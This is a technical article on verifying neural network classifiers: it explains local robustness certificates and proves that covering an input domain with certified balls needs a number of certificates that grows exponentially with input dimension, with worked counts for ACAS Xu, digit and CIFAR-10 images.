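# Covering an input space with local robustness certificates, and why the number of certificates grows exponentially with dimension

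## What a local certificate proves and how certificates would add up

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns one label from a fixed set. These classifiers are highly accurate on many tasks, but a change too small for a person to notice can change the label. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example. A local robustness certificate, or local certificate for short, is a proof that no adversarial example exists within a stated region around one input. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) gave an early form of the definition, in which a network is safe for a region around a data point if every point in the region gets the same label.

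Each certificate covers only a small region, but the people who deploy a classifier want to know about every input it might receive. An obvious approach is to certify many regions that together cover all of those inputs. Whether this works depends mostly on geometry, but also on what the combined certificates are meant to prove.

### Inputs, distances and balls

The classifier uses a function f to give every possible label a score, and its answer F(x) is the label with the highest score at the input x. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), takes the inputs from a bounded set inside the unit cube [0,1]^d, so each input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1. This set is the domain, and d is the input dimension. The dimension is 5 for ACAS Xu (a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions), 784 for a small greyscale image of a digit, and 3,072 for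 a 32-by-32-pixel colour image.

For images, the domain is usually the whole cube, which contains every picture that d pixel values can form. Nearly all of these pictures look like static. Restricting the domain to meaningful images would require a formal description of them, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) observe in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that there generally isn't one.

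Three measures of distance are common. The l1 distance between two inputs adds up the differences in all d coordinates. The l2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, and the l∞ distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate. A ball of radius r around x contains every input within distance r of x. In two dimensions the l1 ball is a diamond, the l2 ball a disc and the l∞ ball a square. In d dimensions the l∞ ball is a cube with sides of length 2r. A radius means little unless the norm (the measure of distance) is also given. For example, if every pixel in a 784-pixel image of a digit gets brighter by 0.1, the image moves 0.1 in l∞ distance, 2.8 in l2 distance and 78.4 in l1 distance.

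### What one certificate proves

A classifier F is ε-robust at x if F(x′) = F(x) for every input x′ within distance ε of x. A local certificate proves this for one x and one ε, called the certified radius.

The certified radius at an input x cannot exceed the distance from x to the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs at which the label changes. A ball that extends past the boundary contains inputs with another label. The certified radius may be much smaller than this distance, either because the proof method is weak or because nobody tried to certify a larger ball. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, note that a binary search finds the largest radius to any desired precision by going up when the proof succeeds and down when it fails. This works because robustness on a ball implies robustness on every smaller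 ball with the same centre.

A local certificate proves that the network gives every point in a ball the same label as the centre, but that label may be wrong. A network that mistakes a street sign for a birdhouse may repeat the mistake throughout the ball, and the proof still holds. To conclude that the network is correct throughout the ball, one must also know that the label at the centre is right and that the right label does not change inside the ball. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume the second condition, that a human observer would put every point of the region in the same class as the point at its centre. They add that such a region is difficult, if not impossible, to define precisely.

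A verifier is a program that looks for certificates. It takes a network, a description of an input region, a property of the output and, in practice, a time limit. It may prove that the property holds, find an input that violates it, or stop without an answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Li and colleagues state the task as minimising the current label's score minus a rival label's score over the ball. If the minimum is above zero for every rival, no rival scores as high as the current label anywhere in the ball, which is what a local certificate has to show.

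A complete verifier solves this problem exactly, so any ball it rejects contains an adversarial example. The problem is NP-complete, and the running time of known exact methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the minimum, which takes much less computation than finding the minimum exactly, and issues a certificate if the bound is above zero. If the bound is zero or less, the result is inconclusive, because the ball may contain an adversarial example or the bound may be too loose.

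In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that searches for a counterexample and then tries incomplete bounds, proved 544 properties on the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which splits a hard query into easier pieces and keeps working on them, proved 1,982, though it also had the advantage of a graphics processor.

Both kinds of certificate can miss rounding effects in the deployed network. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, the new version of the standard language for verifier queries, that networks usually run in finite-precision arithmetic, while verifiers often treat them as idealised functions of exact real numbers. The geometry of covers concerns the idealised function.

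### Certified accuracy

Papers seldom report certificates one at a time. The usual summary is certified accuracy. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) defines it, at radius r, as the fraction of a test set that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate on the l2 ball of radius r. The same definition works for the other norms. (The smoothing method of that paper gives certificates that hold with high probability, so the paper calls its own figures approximate.)

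Ladner and colleagues list results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 test images per network. One convolutional network labels 83.54% of the images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04% at an l∞ radius of 2/255, meaning that every colour value may move by up to two of its 255 steps. A network of the same design for radius 8/255 labels 57.19% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.49%.

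These figures are lower bounds on the share of inputs that are truly robust. As *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains, this is the case for the share that any incomplete verifier certifies, and a time limit has the same effect on a complete one. For the network at radius 2/255, the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on 658 images. Even if the network is correct and robust on all of them, its true robust accuracy is at most 72.62%, so it is between about 66% and 73%.

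A certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 test images means 6,604 certified balls in a cube of 3,072 dimensions. The percentage doesn't measure how much of the cube those balls fill. It does support a statistical estimate for new images from the same source, but that estimate is not a proof about the domain.

### Two things one might prove about a whole domain

The simplest definition of global robustness requires F to be ε-robust at every input, so that F(x) = F(x′) for any two inputs x and x′ in the domain that are within ε of each other. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) criticise this naive definition in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*. A classifier that uses more than one label on the cube cannot satisfy it, because nearby inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary get different labels, so researchers have loosened it.

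Katz and colleagues compare scores instead of labels, and require the scores of two nearby inputs to differ by less than a set amount. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen keep the labels but exempt inputs that the network classifies with low confidence. They measure confidence as the lead of the top score over the next one, and compute the smallest lead above which a given perturbation never changes the label. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an abstention label, which the classifier can return instead of an ordinary label. Two nearby inputs may then get different labels only if one of those labels is the abstention label.

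All these versions concern pairs of inputs, which are awkward for a verifier. The direct encoding uses two copies of the network, with neither input fixed. In 2017 the verifier of Katz and colleagues could handle local robustness for networks of several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks of a few dozen. Such queries have since become easier to express, because the standard that Roy and colleagues describe lets a single query apply one network several times. Still, the gap in difficulty is a good reason to hope for global proofs built from local ones.

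A separate goal is to show that a particular wrong label never occurs in the domain. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines the local form, targeted robustness, as the property that no input in a given region receives the label j. If the region is the whole domain, such as all flight situations in which a left turn would be dangerous, the result is a safety claim that covers all of them.

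This goal differs from global robustness at decision boundaries. Suppose a network answers "cat" or "dog" throughout some domain, and the label to rule out is "truck". The cat–dog boundary violates naive global robustness, but the truck score may be far below the other two on both sides of the boundary and on the boundary itself. A tile that proves "no truck here" can therefore cross the boundary, whereas a local certificate cannot, because it proves a single label. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define an intermediate property, targeted global robustness, which allows a perturbation to turn a confidently recognised dog into a cat but not into a truck. It is still a claim about pairs of inputs.

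Some practical problems require proving that each input in the whole domain individually satisfies a property. In the 2026 competition's cersyve benchmark, networks serve as safety certificates for control systems, and the verifier must prove two conditions at every state in a bounded space of two to six dimensions. The benchmark's proposers say that most existing benchmarks check only small neighbourhoods of data samples or part of the state space.

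### The adding-up lemma

Local certificates do not by themselves establish global robustness because, as Katz and colleagues warn, robustness at the checked points does not necessarily carry over to others. It does carry over if each certificate's radius is larger than the robustness radius required.

Let S be a subset of the domain. A finite list of points x₁, …, x_N is a δ-cover of S if every point of S lies within distance δ of at least one of them. Equivalently, the balls of radius δ around these points together contain S.

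**Lemma.** Suppose x₁, …, x_N is a δ-cover of S, and F has a local certificate of radius δ + ε at each xᵢ. Then F is ε-robust at every point of S.

*Proof.* Take any s in S and any input z within ε of s. Because the list is a δ-cover, some xᵢ lies within δ of s. By the triangle inequality, the distance from z to xᵢ is at most the distance from z to s plus the distance from s to xᵢ, hence at most ε + δ. So s and z both lie in the ball of radius δ + ε around xᵢ. The certificate at xᵢ gives every input in that ball the label F(xᵢ), and therefore F(z) = F(xᵢ) = F(s). ∎

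The argument works for any of the three norms, provided the cover and the certificates use the same one. The balls here include their surface. Some authors, including Li and colleagues, define balls without the surface, in which case the certificates need a radius slightly larger than δ + ε.

Certificates of radius ε do not prove that every point of S is ε-robust, even if their balls cover S. A point just inside the edge of a ball has a certified label, but some of its neighbours within distance ε lie outside the ball, where the certificate does not apply. For example, suppose a network with one-dimensional input assigns the label A below 0.42 and B from 0.42 upwards, ε is 0.1, and S is the segment from 0.2 to 0.4. A certificate of radius 0.1 at 0.3 is valid and covers S, yet the input 0.39 is not 0.1-robust, because 0.43 is only 0.04 away and has the label B. A certificate of radius 0.11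 at 0.3 is also valid, and by the lemma it proves 0.1-robustness for the inputs from 0.29 to 0.31, a much smaller set than the certified ball.

The same reasoning applies to certificates of different sizes. A certificate of radius r proves ε-robustness on the concentric ball of radius r − ε, and proves it nowhere if r is less than ε. These shrunken balls must cover S. The other whole-domain goal, showing that a label j is absent from S, doesn't require shrinking the balls. If each ball in a cover of S has a proof that j is absent from it, then j is absent from S.

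Leino and colleagues prove that two ε-robust points with different labels are more than 2ε apart. If they were 2ε apart or less, the midpoint between them would lie in both balls and would need two labels. Certified balls with different labels therefore never touch, and some space between them always stays uncovered.

The certified radius must cover both the desired robustness ε and the spacing δ of the points, so for a given radius, more robustness requires closer spacing and more points. Each point requires another run of the verifier, and in the tests behind the certified accuracies above, up to 14.33% of a network's images reached the limit of 1,000 seconds. With certificates of radius 0.1 and a target of ε = 0.05, the spacing δ is 0.05. Balls of that radius on the unit interval are segments of length 0.1, so covering it takes only ten runs. But a digit image has 784 dimensions, and Kabaha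 and Drachsler Cohen consider it impractical to cover a high-dimensional space with a finite set of neighbourhoods.

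## How many balls it takes to cover a domain

In the last example, ten certificates cover the unit interval. With the same spacing, a unit square needs a hundred, because each of ten columns needs ten boxes, and a d-dimensional cube needs 10^d. In general, the covering number N(S, r) is the fewest balls of radius r that together contain a set S. In the adding-up lemma, r is the spacing δ. When the aim is to rule out a label, r is the full certified radius. The counts below assume that every certificate in the cover exists, which is optimistic because no certificate for a single label can cross a decision boundary.

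### A lower bound from volume

Suppose N balls of radius r cover S, and let V(r) be the volume of one ball. Their total volume, N · V(r), must be at least the volume of S, and it is larger if the balls overlap or extend outside S. The unit cube has volume 1, so covering it takes at least 1/V(r) balls.

The volume of a ball depends on the norm:

- an l∞ ball has volume (2r)^d
- an l1 ball has volume (2r)^d / d!
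- an l2 ball has volume π^(d/2) r^d / Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial; for even d the denominator is simply (d/2)!

Each formula contains r^d, so halving the radius divides the volume by 2^d, and the bound on the number of balls grows by the same factor.

A digit image with 784 pixels, each scaled to between 0 and 1, is a point in a 784-dimensional cube with side 1. An l2 ball of radius 1 in this space has volume π^392 / 392!, which is about 10^194.9 / 10^848.0, or 10^−653. The cube has volume 1, so covering it takes at least about 10^653 such balls. Each ball is twice as wide as the cube's side but small compared with the distance between opposite corners, which is √784 = 28.

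The volume bound can also be far too low. For l∞ balls of radius 0.49 in 784 dimensions, it gives about 7.6 million. Covering the cube actually takes 2^784 balls, or about 10^236, because the cube has 2^784 corners and each ball, a box with sides of 0.98, can contain only one of them.

### Packings and an exact count for boxes

The corners in that example form a packing, a set of points in which every two are more than some distance t apart. The packing number P(S, t) is the size of the largest such set in S. It bounds the covering number from both sides:

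P(S, 2r) ≤ N(S, r) ≤ P(S, r).

The left inequality holds because two points in one ball of radius r are at most 2r apart, so packing points that are more than 2r apart must lie in different balls. For the right inequality, we choose points of S one at a time, each more than r from all the earlier ones. When no such point remains, every point of S lies within r of a chosen one, so the balls of radius r around the chosen points cover S.

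This procedure always stops. The balls of radius r/2 around the chosen points do not overlap, and they all lie inside the set S enlarged by r/2, so their number is at most the volume of the enlarged set divided by V(r/2). *Covering large-dimensional Euclidean spaces by random translates of a given convex body* (Bukh, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses a volume bound of this kind to control the size of a fine net of points. For l∞ balls in the unit cube, the enlarged cube has sides of 1 + r and the balls of radius r/2 are cubes with sides of r, so (1 + 1/r)^d balls are always enough. The lower bound from volume is (1/(2r))^d. Both bounds are exponential in d, so only the base of the exponential remains uncertain.

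For boxes, a short argument settles the base too. Let m be 1/(2r) rounded up to a whole number, written ⌈1/(2r)⌉.

A set of m^d balls is enough to cover the cube. Cutting every side into m equal pieces divides the cube into m^d cells with sides of length 1/m. Since 1/m is at most 2r, an l∞ ball of radius r around the centre of a cell contains the whole cell.

At least m^d balls are necessary. This is trivial if m is 1. Otherwise, m equally spaced values from 0 to 1 are 1/(m − 1) apart, which is more than 2r because m − 1 is less than 1/(2r). The m^d points whose coordinates all come from these values therefore form a packing with gaps above 2r, so each must lie in a different ball.

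The covering number of the d-dimensional unit cube by l∞ balls of radius r is ⌈1/(2r)⌉^d. The l1 and l2 balls of the same radius fit inside the l∞ ball, so covering the cube with them takes at least as many.

*Covering numbers of metric spaces* (Cieliebak and Cieliebak, 2026) proves a more general result that implies the same formula. If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, and one of two spaces is a subset of the line, then the covering number of their product is the product of their covering numbers. This rule does not hold for every pair of spaces. The paper's counterexample uses four points evenly spaced around a circle. Two balls with a radius of one step cover the circle, so the rule would give four balls for the product of two such circles, which has 16 points, but it needs only three. Pixel values lie on a line, so the rule does hold for the inputs of image classifiers.

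### The counts for real input sizes

| Inputs, scaled to the unit cube | d | Norm and radius | Balls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | l∞, 0.1 | exactly 5^5 = 3,125 |
| Digit image | 784 | l∞, 0.1 | exactly 5^784, about 10^548 |
| Digit image | 784 | l2, 1 | at least about 10^653 |
| Digit image | 784 | l1, 10 | at least about 10^910 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | l∞, 8/255 | exactly 16^3072, about 10^3699 |
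| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | l∞, 2/255 | exactly 64^3072, about 10^5549 |

For the collision-avoidance network, the cover is practical. Even if each of the 3,125 runs took 1,000 seconds, one machine would finish in 36 days, and the runs are independent, so many machines can share them. A billion runs would be enough for 12 dimensions at this radius, but not for 13, since 5^12 is about 244 million and 5^13 is about 1.2 billion. Digit images would need about 10^548 certificates, and a machine that had issued 10^18 a second since the Big Bang would have issued fewer than 10^36.

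Proving robustness takes more balls than ruling out a label. At the spacing of 0.05 from the earlier example, the number of balls rises to 10^5 for ACAS Xu and 10^784 for digits.

Larger certificates would still leave the number of balls growing exponentially with dimension. Covering the cube with l∞ balls of any radius below 0.5 takes at least 2^d balls, because no ball can contain two corners. A single ball of radius 0.5 around the uniform mid-grey image would cover the cube. However, a classifier cannot have certificates of that radius at two images with different labels, because both balls would contain the mid-grey image, which can have only one label. So if a classifier has certificates of one common radius at images of two classes, that radius is below 0.5, and covering the cube takes at least 10^236 balls for digits.

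MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. An l∞ box of radius 0.1 has volume 0.2^784, or about 10^−548. If every training image had a certificate of this size, and none of the boxes overlapped or extended outside the unit cube, together they would fill about 10^−543 of it. Ten times as many images would raise that to about 10^−542. Real digits occupy only a small part of the cube, so this fraction does not measure how well the boxes cover the digits.

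The same exponential appears in learning theory. In *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) bound how much worse a robust classifier can do on new data than on its training data. The bound grows with the number of balls needed to cover the training inputs. A few balls may be enough if the inputs are concentrated, but in the worst case the balls must cover the whole cube, which takes on the order of (1/α)^d balls of radius α. Pinot and colleagues concede that the bound gives no meaningful insight in that case.

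### What better arrangements can save

A grid covers the domain with the fewest possible l∞ balls. Round balls must overlap to cover it, and the amount of overlap depends on where their centres are.

The covering density measures the waste. It is the total volume of the balls divided by the volume they cover, or equivalently the average number of balls that contain a point, so it is never below 1. When the balls are small compared with the domain, the number needed is roughly the volume bound times the lowest possible density.

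A grid is a very inefficient way to arrange l2 balls in high dimension. In 784 dimensions, the largest cube inside a ball of radius 1 has a diagonal of 2, so its side is 2/28 = 1/14. Covering the unit cube with a grid of these smaller cubes takes 14^784 balls, or about 10^899, while the lower bound from volume is about 10^653. The grid's density, which is the ratio of these two numbers, is about 10^245, so a better arrangement could use far fewer balls.

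In 1957 Rogers proved that copies of any convex body can cover d-dimensional space with a density of about d ln d. *On some covering problems in geometry* (2014) recounts that earlier upper bounds were exponential in d. One way to prove such a result combines random placement with a fine net of points, and a short calculation recovers the leading term. Balls placed at random with density θ all miss a given point with probability about e^(−θ). The net is fine enough that, once its points are covered, slightly enlarging the balls covers the space between them. It has about e^(d ln d) points per ball's worth of volume, ignoring smaller terms in the exponent. When θ is a little above d ln d, the balls miss fewer than one of those points on average, and adding one ball for each missed point completes the cover.

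In *Covering spheres with spheres*, Dumer halved the upper bound on the density for l2 balls to about (d ln d)/2. Coxeter, Few and Rogers proved the best lower bound, about 0.22d, in 1959. At d = 784, the leading terms of these bounds are roughly 2,600 and 175. The formulas describe the limit of large d, so these figures are only indicative. By these figures, the best arrangement could need anywhere from hundreds to thousands of times as many balls as the volume bound, which is itself a number with more than 600 digits.

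Bukh and colleagues call closing this gap a major open problem. They also show that random placement, the method behind the best known covers, needs a density of at least about (d ln d)/2 for any convex body, and about d ln d for a cube, the worst shape for this method. In 784 dimensions, certifying boxes around randomly chosen inputs would therefore take thousands of times more boxes than a grid, even before allowing for the edges of the domain.

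Progress in 2026 has mostly concerned lattices, in which the centres repeat in a single regular pattern. Li and Liu (2026), in *Nearly Sharp Bounds for Lattice Coverings by Convex Bodies*, proved that the density needed for the worst convex body is d ln d, up to a factor that grows only like a power of ln ln d. Earlier results had placed it between order d and order d². Their result also improves the bound for round balls in *New upper bound for lattice covering by spheres* (2025), which had lowered a bound that had stood since 1959. In six and seven dimensions, Ahrend and Dutour Sikirić (2026), in *New best-known coverings, packing-coverings and quantizers in low dimensions*, found thinner covers by round balls than any known before. The best possible cover is known only in one and two dimensions, or up to five if the centres must form a lattice.

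None of this helps with verification. The old upper bound for lattices, d², is only about 600,000 for digit images, so even the best density imaginable would remove at most six digits from the count. The count grows exponentially because of the volume of one ball, which doesn't depend on how the balls are arranged.

The density results concern covers of all space, and *Sharp approximate Carathéodory theorem and application to iterated Delaunay refinement* (2026) uses a formula that extends them to a bounded region only in the limit of small radii. An l2 radius of 1 in the unit cube is far from that limit. Nearly every point of a 784-dimensional cube is close to some of its 1,568 faces, so part of a typical ball's volume lies outside the cube and is wasted. The number of balls needed at that radius may therefore be well above 10^653, although the grid gives an upper bound of about 10^899.

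### Pixels with 256 values

Each colour value in a digital image is one of 256 whole numbers, so the domain is finite rather than a continuous cube. Huang and colleagues use this fact to justify a search over discrete steps. In principle, one could run the network on every image, but there are 256^3072 possible CIFAR-10 images, about 10^7398.

Covering the finite set of images takes fewer boxes than there are images, but as many as covering the continuous cube. An l∞ ball of radius 8/255 around an image contains at most 17 values of each coordinate. Fifteen such ranges cover at most 255 of the 256 values, so each coordinate needs sixteen. The theorem of Cieliebak and Cieliebak applies to any subset of the line, including a set of 256 points, so the finite domain also needs 16^3072 boxes.

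### Why the cover may not leave a hole

Certifying only part of the domain does not prove that the property holds on the rest. This can be shown with an adversary argument, which involves constructing a second network that has all the same certificates but breaks the property outside the certified part.

Suppose a finite set of certificates proves that a network never outputs a forbidden label j inside certain balls, and suppose the balls leave some part of the domain uncovered. The balls include their surfaces, so there is a point z in the hole with a little room around it: for some ρ > 0, no input within l∞ distance ρ of z belongs to any certified ball. Now change the network by adding

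M · max(0, ρ − ‖x − z‖∞)

to the score of label j, where ‖x − z‖∞ is the l∞ distance from x to z. The added term is a small pyramid. It equals Mρ at z and falls to zero at distance ρ. If M is large enough, the new network outputs j at z.

Ordinary networks can compute the new function. Neurons in a ReLU network apply max(0, t). Since |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t) and max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a), a few extra layers of these neurons produce the pyramid exactly.

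The two networks agree on every certified ball, so every certificate for the old network is also true of the new one. Any rule that concluded from these certificates that j never occurs would draw the same conclusion about the new network, where it is false. Choosing the balls adaptively doesn't help, because the answers are the same for both networks at every step, so the method makes the same choices for both. A method that learns only what happens inside balls of radius at most r must therefore examine at least N(S, r) of them before it can rule out j on S.

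Certificates around the training images would almost certainly miss even a randomly placed pyramid whose base is as large as one of the certified boxes. Suppose an adversary places the centre of a pyramid with ρ = 0.1 uniformly at random in the cube of digit images. The pyramid touches a given box of radius 0.1 only if its centre lies within 0.2 of the box's centre, which has a probability of at most 0.4^784. With boxes around all 60,000 training images, the chance that the pyramid touches any of them is at most about 10^−307.

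The argument depends on what the method learns about the network. A verifier may read every weight, but a local certificate describes the network's behavior in only one ball. A method that reasons from the weights about the whole domain at once can tell the two networks apart, and different limits apply to it. Tiles of other shapes must also leave no hole, but N(S, r) counts only balls, so it doesn't give the number of such tiles needed.

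### Samples, margins and Lipschitz constants

Running a network on one input takes much less computation than verifying a ball, but it checks only that point, and finitely many points cannot cover a continuous domain. Grid-based methods therefore need an assumption about how the network behaves between samples.

DLV, the verification tool of Huang and colleagues, moves through a region in discrete steps. Its theory assumes that the steps are minimal, meaning that if both ends of a step have the same label, so does every point between them. Checking the ends is then enough. If the assumption fails, the check can miss points with a different label. For example, Huang and colleagues trained a network to tell points above a curve from points below it, then checked nine points, one unit apart, in a 2-by-2 square. All nine received the same label, although the square also contained points with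 the other label. A finer search in the network's first hidden layer found one of them.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal steps is impractical. For images, one can instead use steps of a single pixel value, but an exhaustive search must then check every possible image in the region, up to 256^d of them. DLV reduces the work by dividing the region's dimensions into groups, called features, and treating the groups as independent. A search of order 2^(a+b) over two groups of sizes a and b then becomes two searches of order 2^a and 2^b. This greatly reduces the work if the groups are independent, which is a further assumption. Even so, they report that verification is exponential in the number of features and prohibitively complex for larger images.

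A Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the scores can change, can replace the assumption about steps. Let w(x) be the highest score at x minus the score of the forbidden label j. If w has Lipschitz constant K, then w(y) is at least w(x) − K‖x − y‖, which is positive for every y closer to x than w(x)/K. One run of the network at x therefore certifies that the network doesn't output j anywhere in a ball of radius just under w(x)/K around x. To certify a single label instead, one defines w as that label's score minus the highest score among the other labels.

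A larger margin or a smaller K gives a larger ball. If the margin is 0.5 everywhere and K is 5 in the l∞ norm, each sample certifies a radius of just under 0.1, and covering the digit cube still takes at least 5^784 samples. If the margin is γ everywhere, the number of samples is at least ⌈K/(2γ)⌉^d. Training a network to have a smaller K lowers the base, but the exponent remains d. A single sample at the centre covers the whole cube once K is below 2γ, but covering it takes 2^d samples when K is only slightly above 2γ.

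No other method that knows only K and the values at its samples can avoid this count. Suppose w equals γ at every sample, and some point z is more than γ/K from all of them. Consider the function

w′(x) = min(γ, K‖x − z‖ − η)

for a small positive number η. It changes no faster than K allows, and if η is small enough it equals γ at every sample. At z it equals −η, so j beats the other labels there. The samples can't distinguish w′ from a function that equals γ everywhere. This is the adversary's pyramid again, except that K now limits how steep its sides can be, and hence how small a hole it fits into.

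An algorithm can still use fewer samples when the margin varies. In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska search for the minimum of a function such as w over a region. When the input is one-dimensional, each sample y gives the lower bound w(y) − K|x − y| on w(x), which peaks at y and falls linearly on both sides. The highest of these bounds at each x forms a sawtooth line beneath the graph of w. The algorithm samples next at the x where the sawtooth is lowest, and stops when the sawtooth's lowest value is within a chosen tolerance τ of the lowest value of w sampled so far.

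Between two samples with equal values and a gap g, the sawtooth dips by Kg/2. Where w is flat and close to its minimum, the gaps must therefore shrink to 2τ/K, which takes about K/(2τ) samples per unit of length. Where w is well above its minimum, wide gaps are enough, so the algorithm takes few samples.

For several inputs, Ruan and colleagues nest these searches. The outer search varies the first input, and each value it uses is the result of a complete search over the second input, and so on for the remaining inputs. If each search takes p samples, d nested searches take p^d samples. A refinement that chooses among all the open searches at once reduces the work, but the worst case remains exponential, as the lower bound above implies.

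The method's advantage is that its running time depends on the number of inputs that vary, and hardly at all on the size of the network. On six small networks with two inputs, it took about 5 seconds on average on a laptop. This was nearly 100 times faster than the published times for the 2017 verifier of Katz and colleagues, which were measured on a more powerful machine. Ruan and colleagues also applied the method to networks of up to 19 layers that classify digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, letting only eight pixels vary at a time, each over its full range from 0 to 1. For one image of a zero, the network's confidence was 99.95%, and they showed that no setting of the eight pixels lowers it below 74.36%.

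The result covers much more than a small ball would in those eight directions. But the other 188 pixels stay fixed, so the region is an eight-dimensional slice of a 196-dimensional cube and has zero 196-dimensional volume.

The guarantee also requires K to be large enough. A K that is too small makes the certificates false, while one that is too large only wastes samples. To speed up the search, Ruan and colleagues propose estimating K during the run by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring samples by a factor above 1. They argue that this estimate ends up above the true constant as the samples become infinitely dense. With finitely many samples, however, the estimate can miss a narrow spike between two of them, so a proof needs a bound on K derived from the network's weights.

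## Why gaps at decision boundaries cannot be closed

In the counts so far, we assumed that every ball in a cover has a certificate. If each certificate must prove that its whole ball has a single label, no such cover exists for a classifier that uses two or more labels on a connected domain, even in one dimension.

A set is closed if it contains every point of the domain that its members come arbitrarily close to. A domain is connected if it is not the union of two non-empty closed sets that do not overlap. The unit cube is connected.

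**Proposition.** Suppose F assigns at least two labels on a connected domain. Then (a) for every ε > 0, some input is not ε-robust, and (b) no finite set of balls with local certificates covers the domain.

*Proof.* (a) Suppose every input were ε-robust. Let A contain the inputs with one label, and let B contain the rest. Every point of A is more than ε from every point of B, so neither set has a limit point in the other. Since A and B together make up the domain, both are closed. They are also non-empty and disjoint, which is impossible if the domain is connected.

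(b) Suppose finitely many certified balls covered the domain. Let A be the union of the balls with one particular label, and let B be the union of the others. Each ball includes its surface and is therefore closed, and a union of finitely many closed sets is closed. A and B cannot overlap, because an input has only one label. This is the same contradiction. ∎

Izza and Marques-Silva prove three related propositions for classifiers with real-valued inputs and at least two labels. Their Proposition 2 is part (a) for the whole input space. Proposition 3 is that some input is not locally robust at any radius. One such input lies on the straight line from an input with label A to an input with another label, at the point z where the initial stretch of label A ends. Inputs with label A and inputs with another label both lie arbitrarily close to z, so every ball around z contains at least two labels.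 In Proposition 4, they conclude that nobody can certify the robustness of such a classifier.

Leino and colleagues had already remarked in 2021 that local robustness cannot hold at every point. Izza and Marques-Silva add a criticism of certification in practice, which they illustrate with a very small classifier.

### A classifier with one input

The classifier takes a single real number x as input and was trained on five points with a standard software package. It assigns label 1 if 0.93198992x − 0.64735516 ≥ 0 and label 0 otherwise, so the label changes at x = 0.69459459. It classifies all five training points correctly.

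| Training point | Label | Distance to the threshold | Segment covered at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6946 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3946 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2946 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.0054 | none |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.3054 | 0.9 to 1 |

At radius 0.1, four of the five points have certificates, and these cover exactly half of the interval from 0 to 1. At any radius below 0.0054, all five points have certificates. Izza and Marques-Silva warn that someone who checked only these points would declare the classifier robust at such a radius, although the threshold point is not robust at any radius.

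Making each ball as large as possible nearly closes the gap. A ball around 0 can have any radius below 0.6946, and a ball around 1 can have a radius of 0.3054. Together they cover everything except an arbitrarily short segment just below the threshold. If the balls excluded their surfaces, the largest ones would miss only the threshold point.

Even so, the inputs between 0.5946 and 0.7946, a fifth of the interval, are not 0.1-robust, no matter how good the verifier is.

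In high dimension, this band of non-robust inputs can fill almost the whole domain. Consider a classifier that labels a digit image "bright" if its average pixel value is at least 0.5, and "dark" otherwise. In an image of random static, the average of the 784 pixels is close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. Moving every pixel by 0.1 in the same direction, or as far as its range allows, typically shifts the average by about 0.095. This is enough to change the label of all but a tiny fraction of such images, so fewer than one in ten million is 0.1-robust in the l∞ norm.

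### Inputs with discrete values

A domain of digital images is finite and therefore not connected, so the proposition does not apply to it. A complete cover exists in principle, because a ball of radius less than 1/255 contains a single image and so has one label. But robustness to the smallest possible change still fails somewhere. If one turns an image with label A into an image with label B by changing one pixel at a time, the label must change at some step, so some two images that differ in a single pixel have different labels.

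Izza and Marques-Silva extend their propositions to categorical features and to real values rounded to a fixed step. For categorical features, they use the Hamming distance (the number of features that differ). If ε is below 1, no feature may change, so every input is trivially robust. If ε is at least 1, the three negative results still hold. For rounded real values, the results hold if ε is at least one step.

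They also searched for such pairs of inputs in 13 binarized networks, whose neurons output only two values. Eight of the networks classify digits and five classify CIFAR-10 images, and the largest has 6,244 neurons. The search allowed either one pixel to change freely or every pixel to move by one rounding step. This step was 0.064 for the colour images but 0.61 for the digits, so the two digit images in a pair need not look alike. The search found a pair with different labels for every network in both settings, taking at most 158 seconds on a laptop. Such pairs were certain to exist, so the experiment's contribution is to show how quickly a solver can find them, even in networks far larger than those for which the 2017 verifier could prove any form of global robustness.

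### Why larger balls do not rescue the cover

When the classifier had one input, two balls of the largest possible size left almost no gap. For a high-dimensional example, suppose the same classifier receives a digit image, applies its threshold of 0.6946 to the first pixel and ignores the other 783.

On the side with label 0, a single l∞ ball is still enough. Its centre has a first pixel of 0 and all other pixels at 0.5, and any radius from 0.5 to just below 0.6946 covers the full range of the ignored pixels. On the side with label 1, every input is within 0.3054 of the boundary, so the balls are boxes with sides of at most 0.611. Each box can contain only one corner of the 783-dimensional cube formed by the ignored pixels, so covering this side takes 2^783 certificates, about 10^236, even though the label depends on only one pixel.

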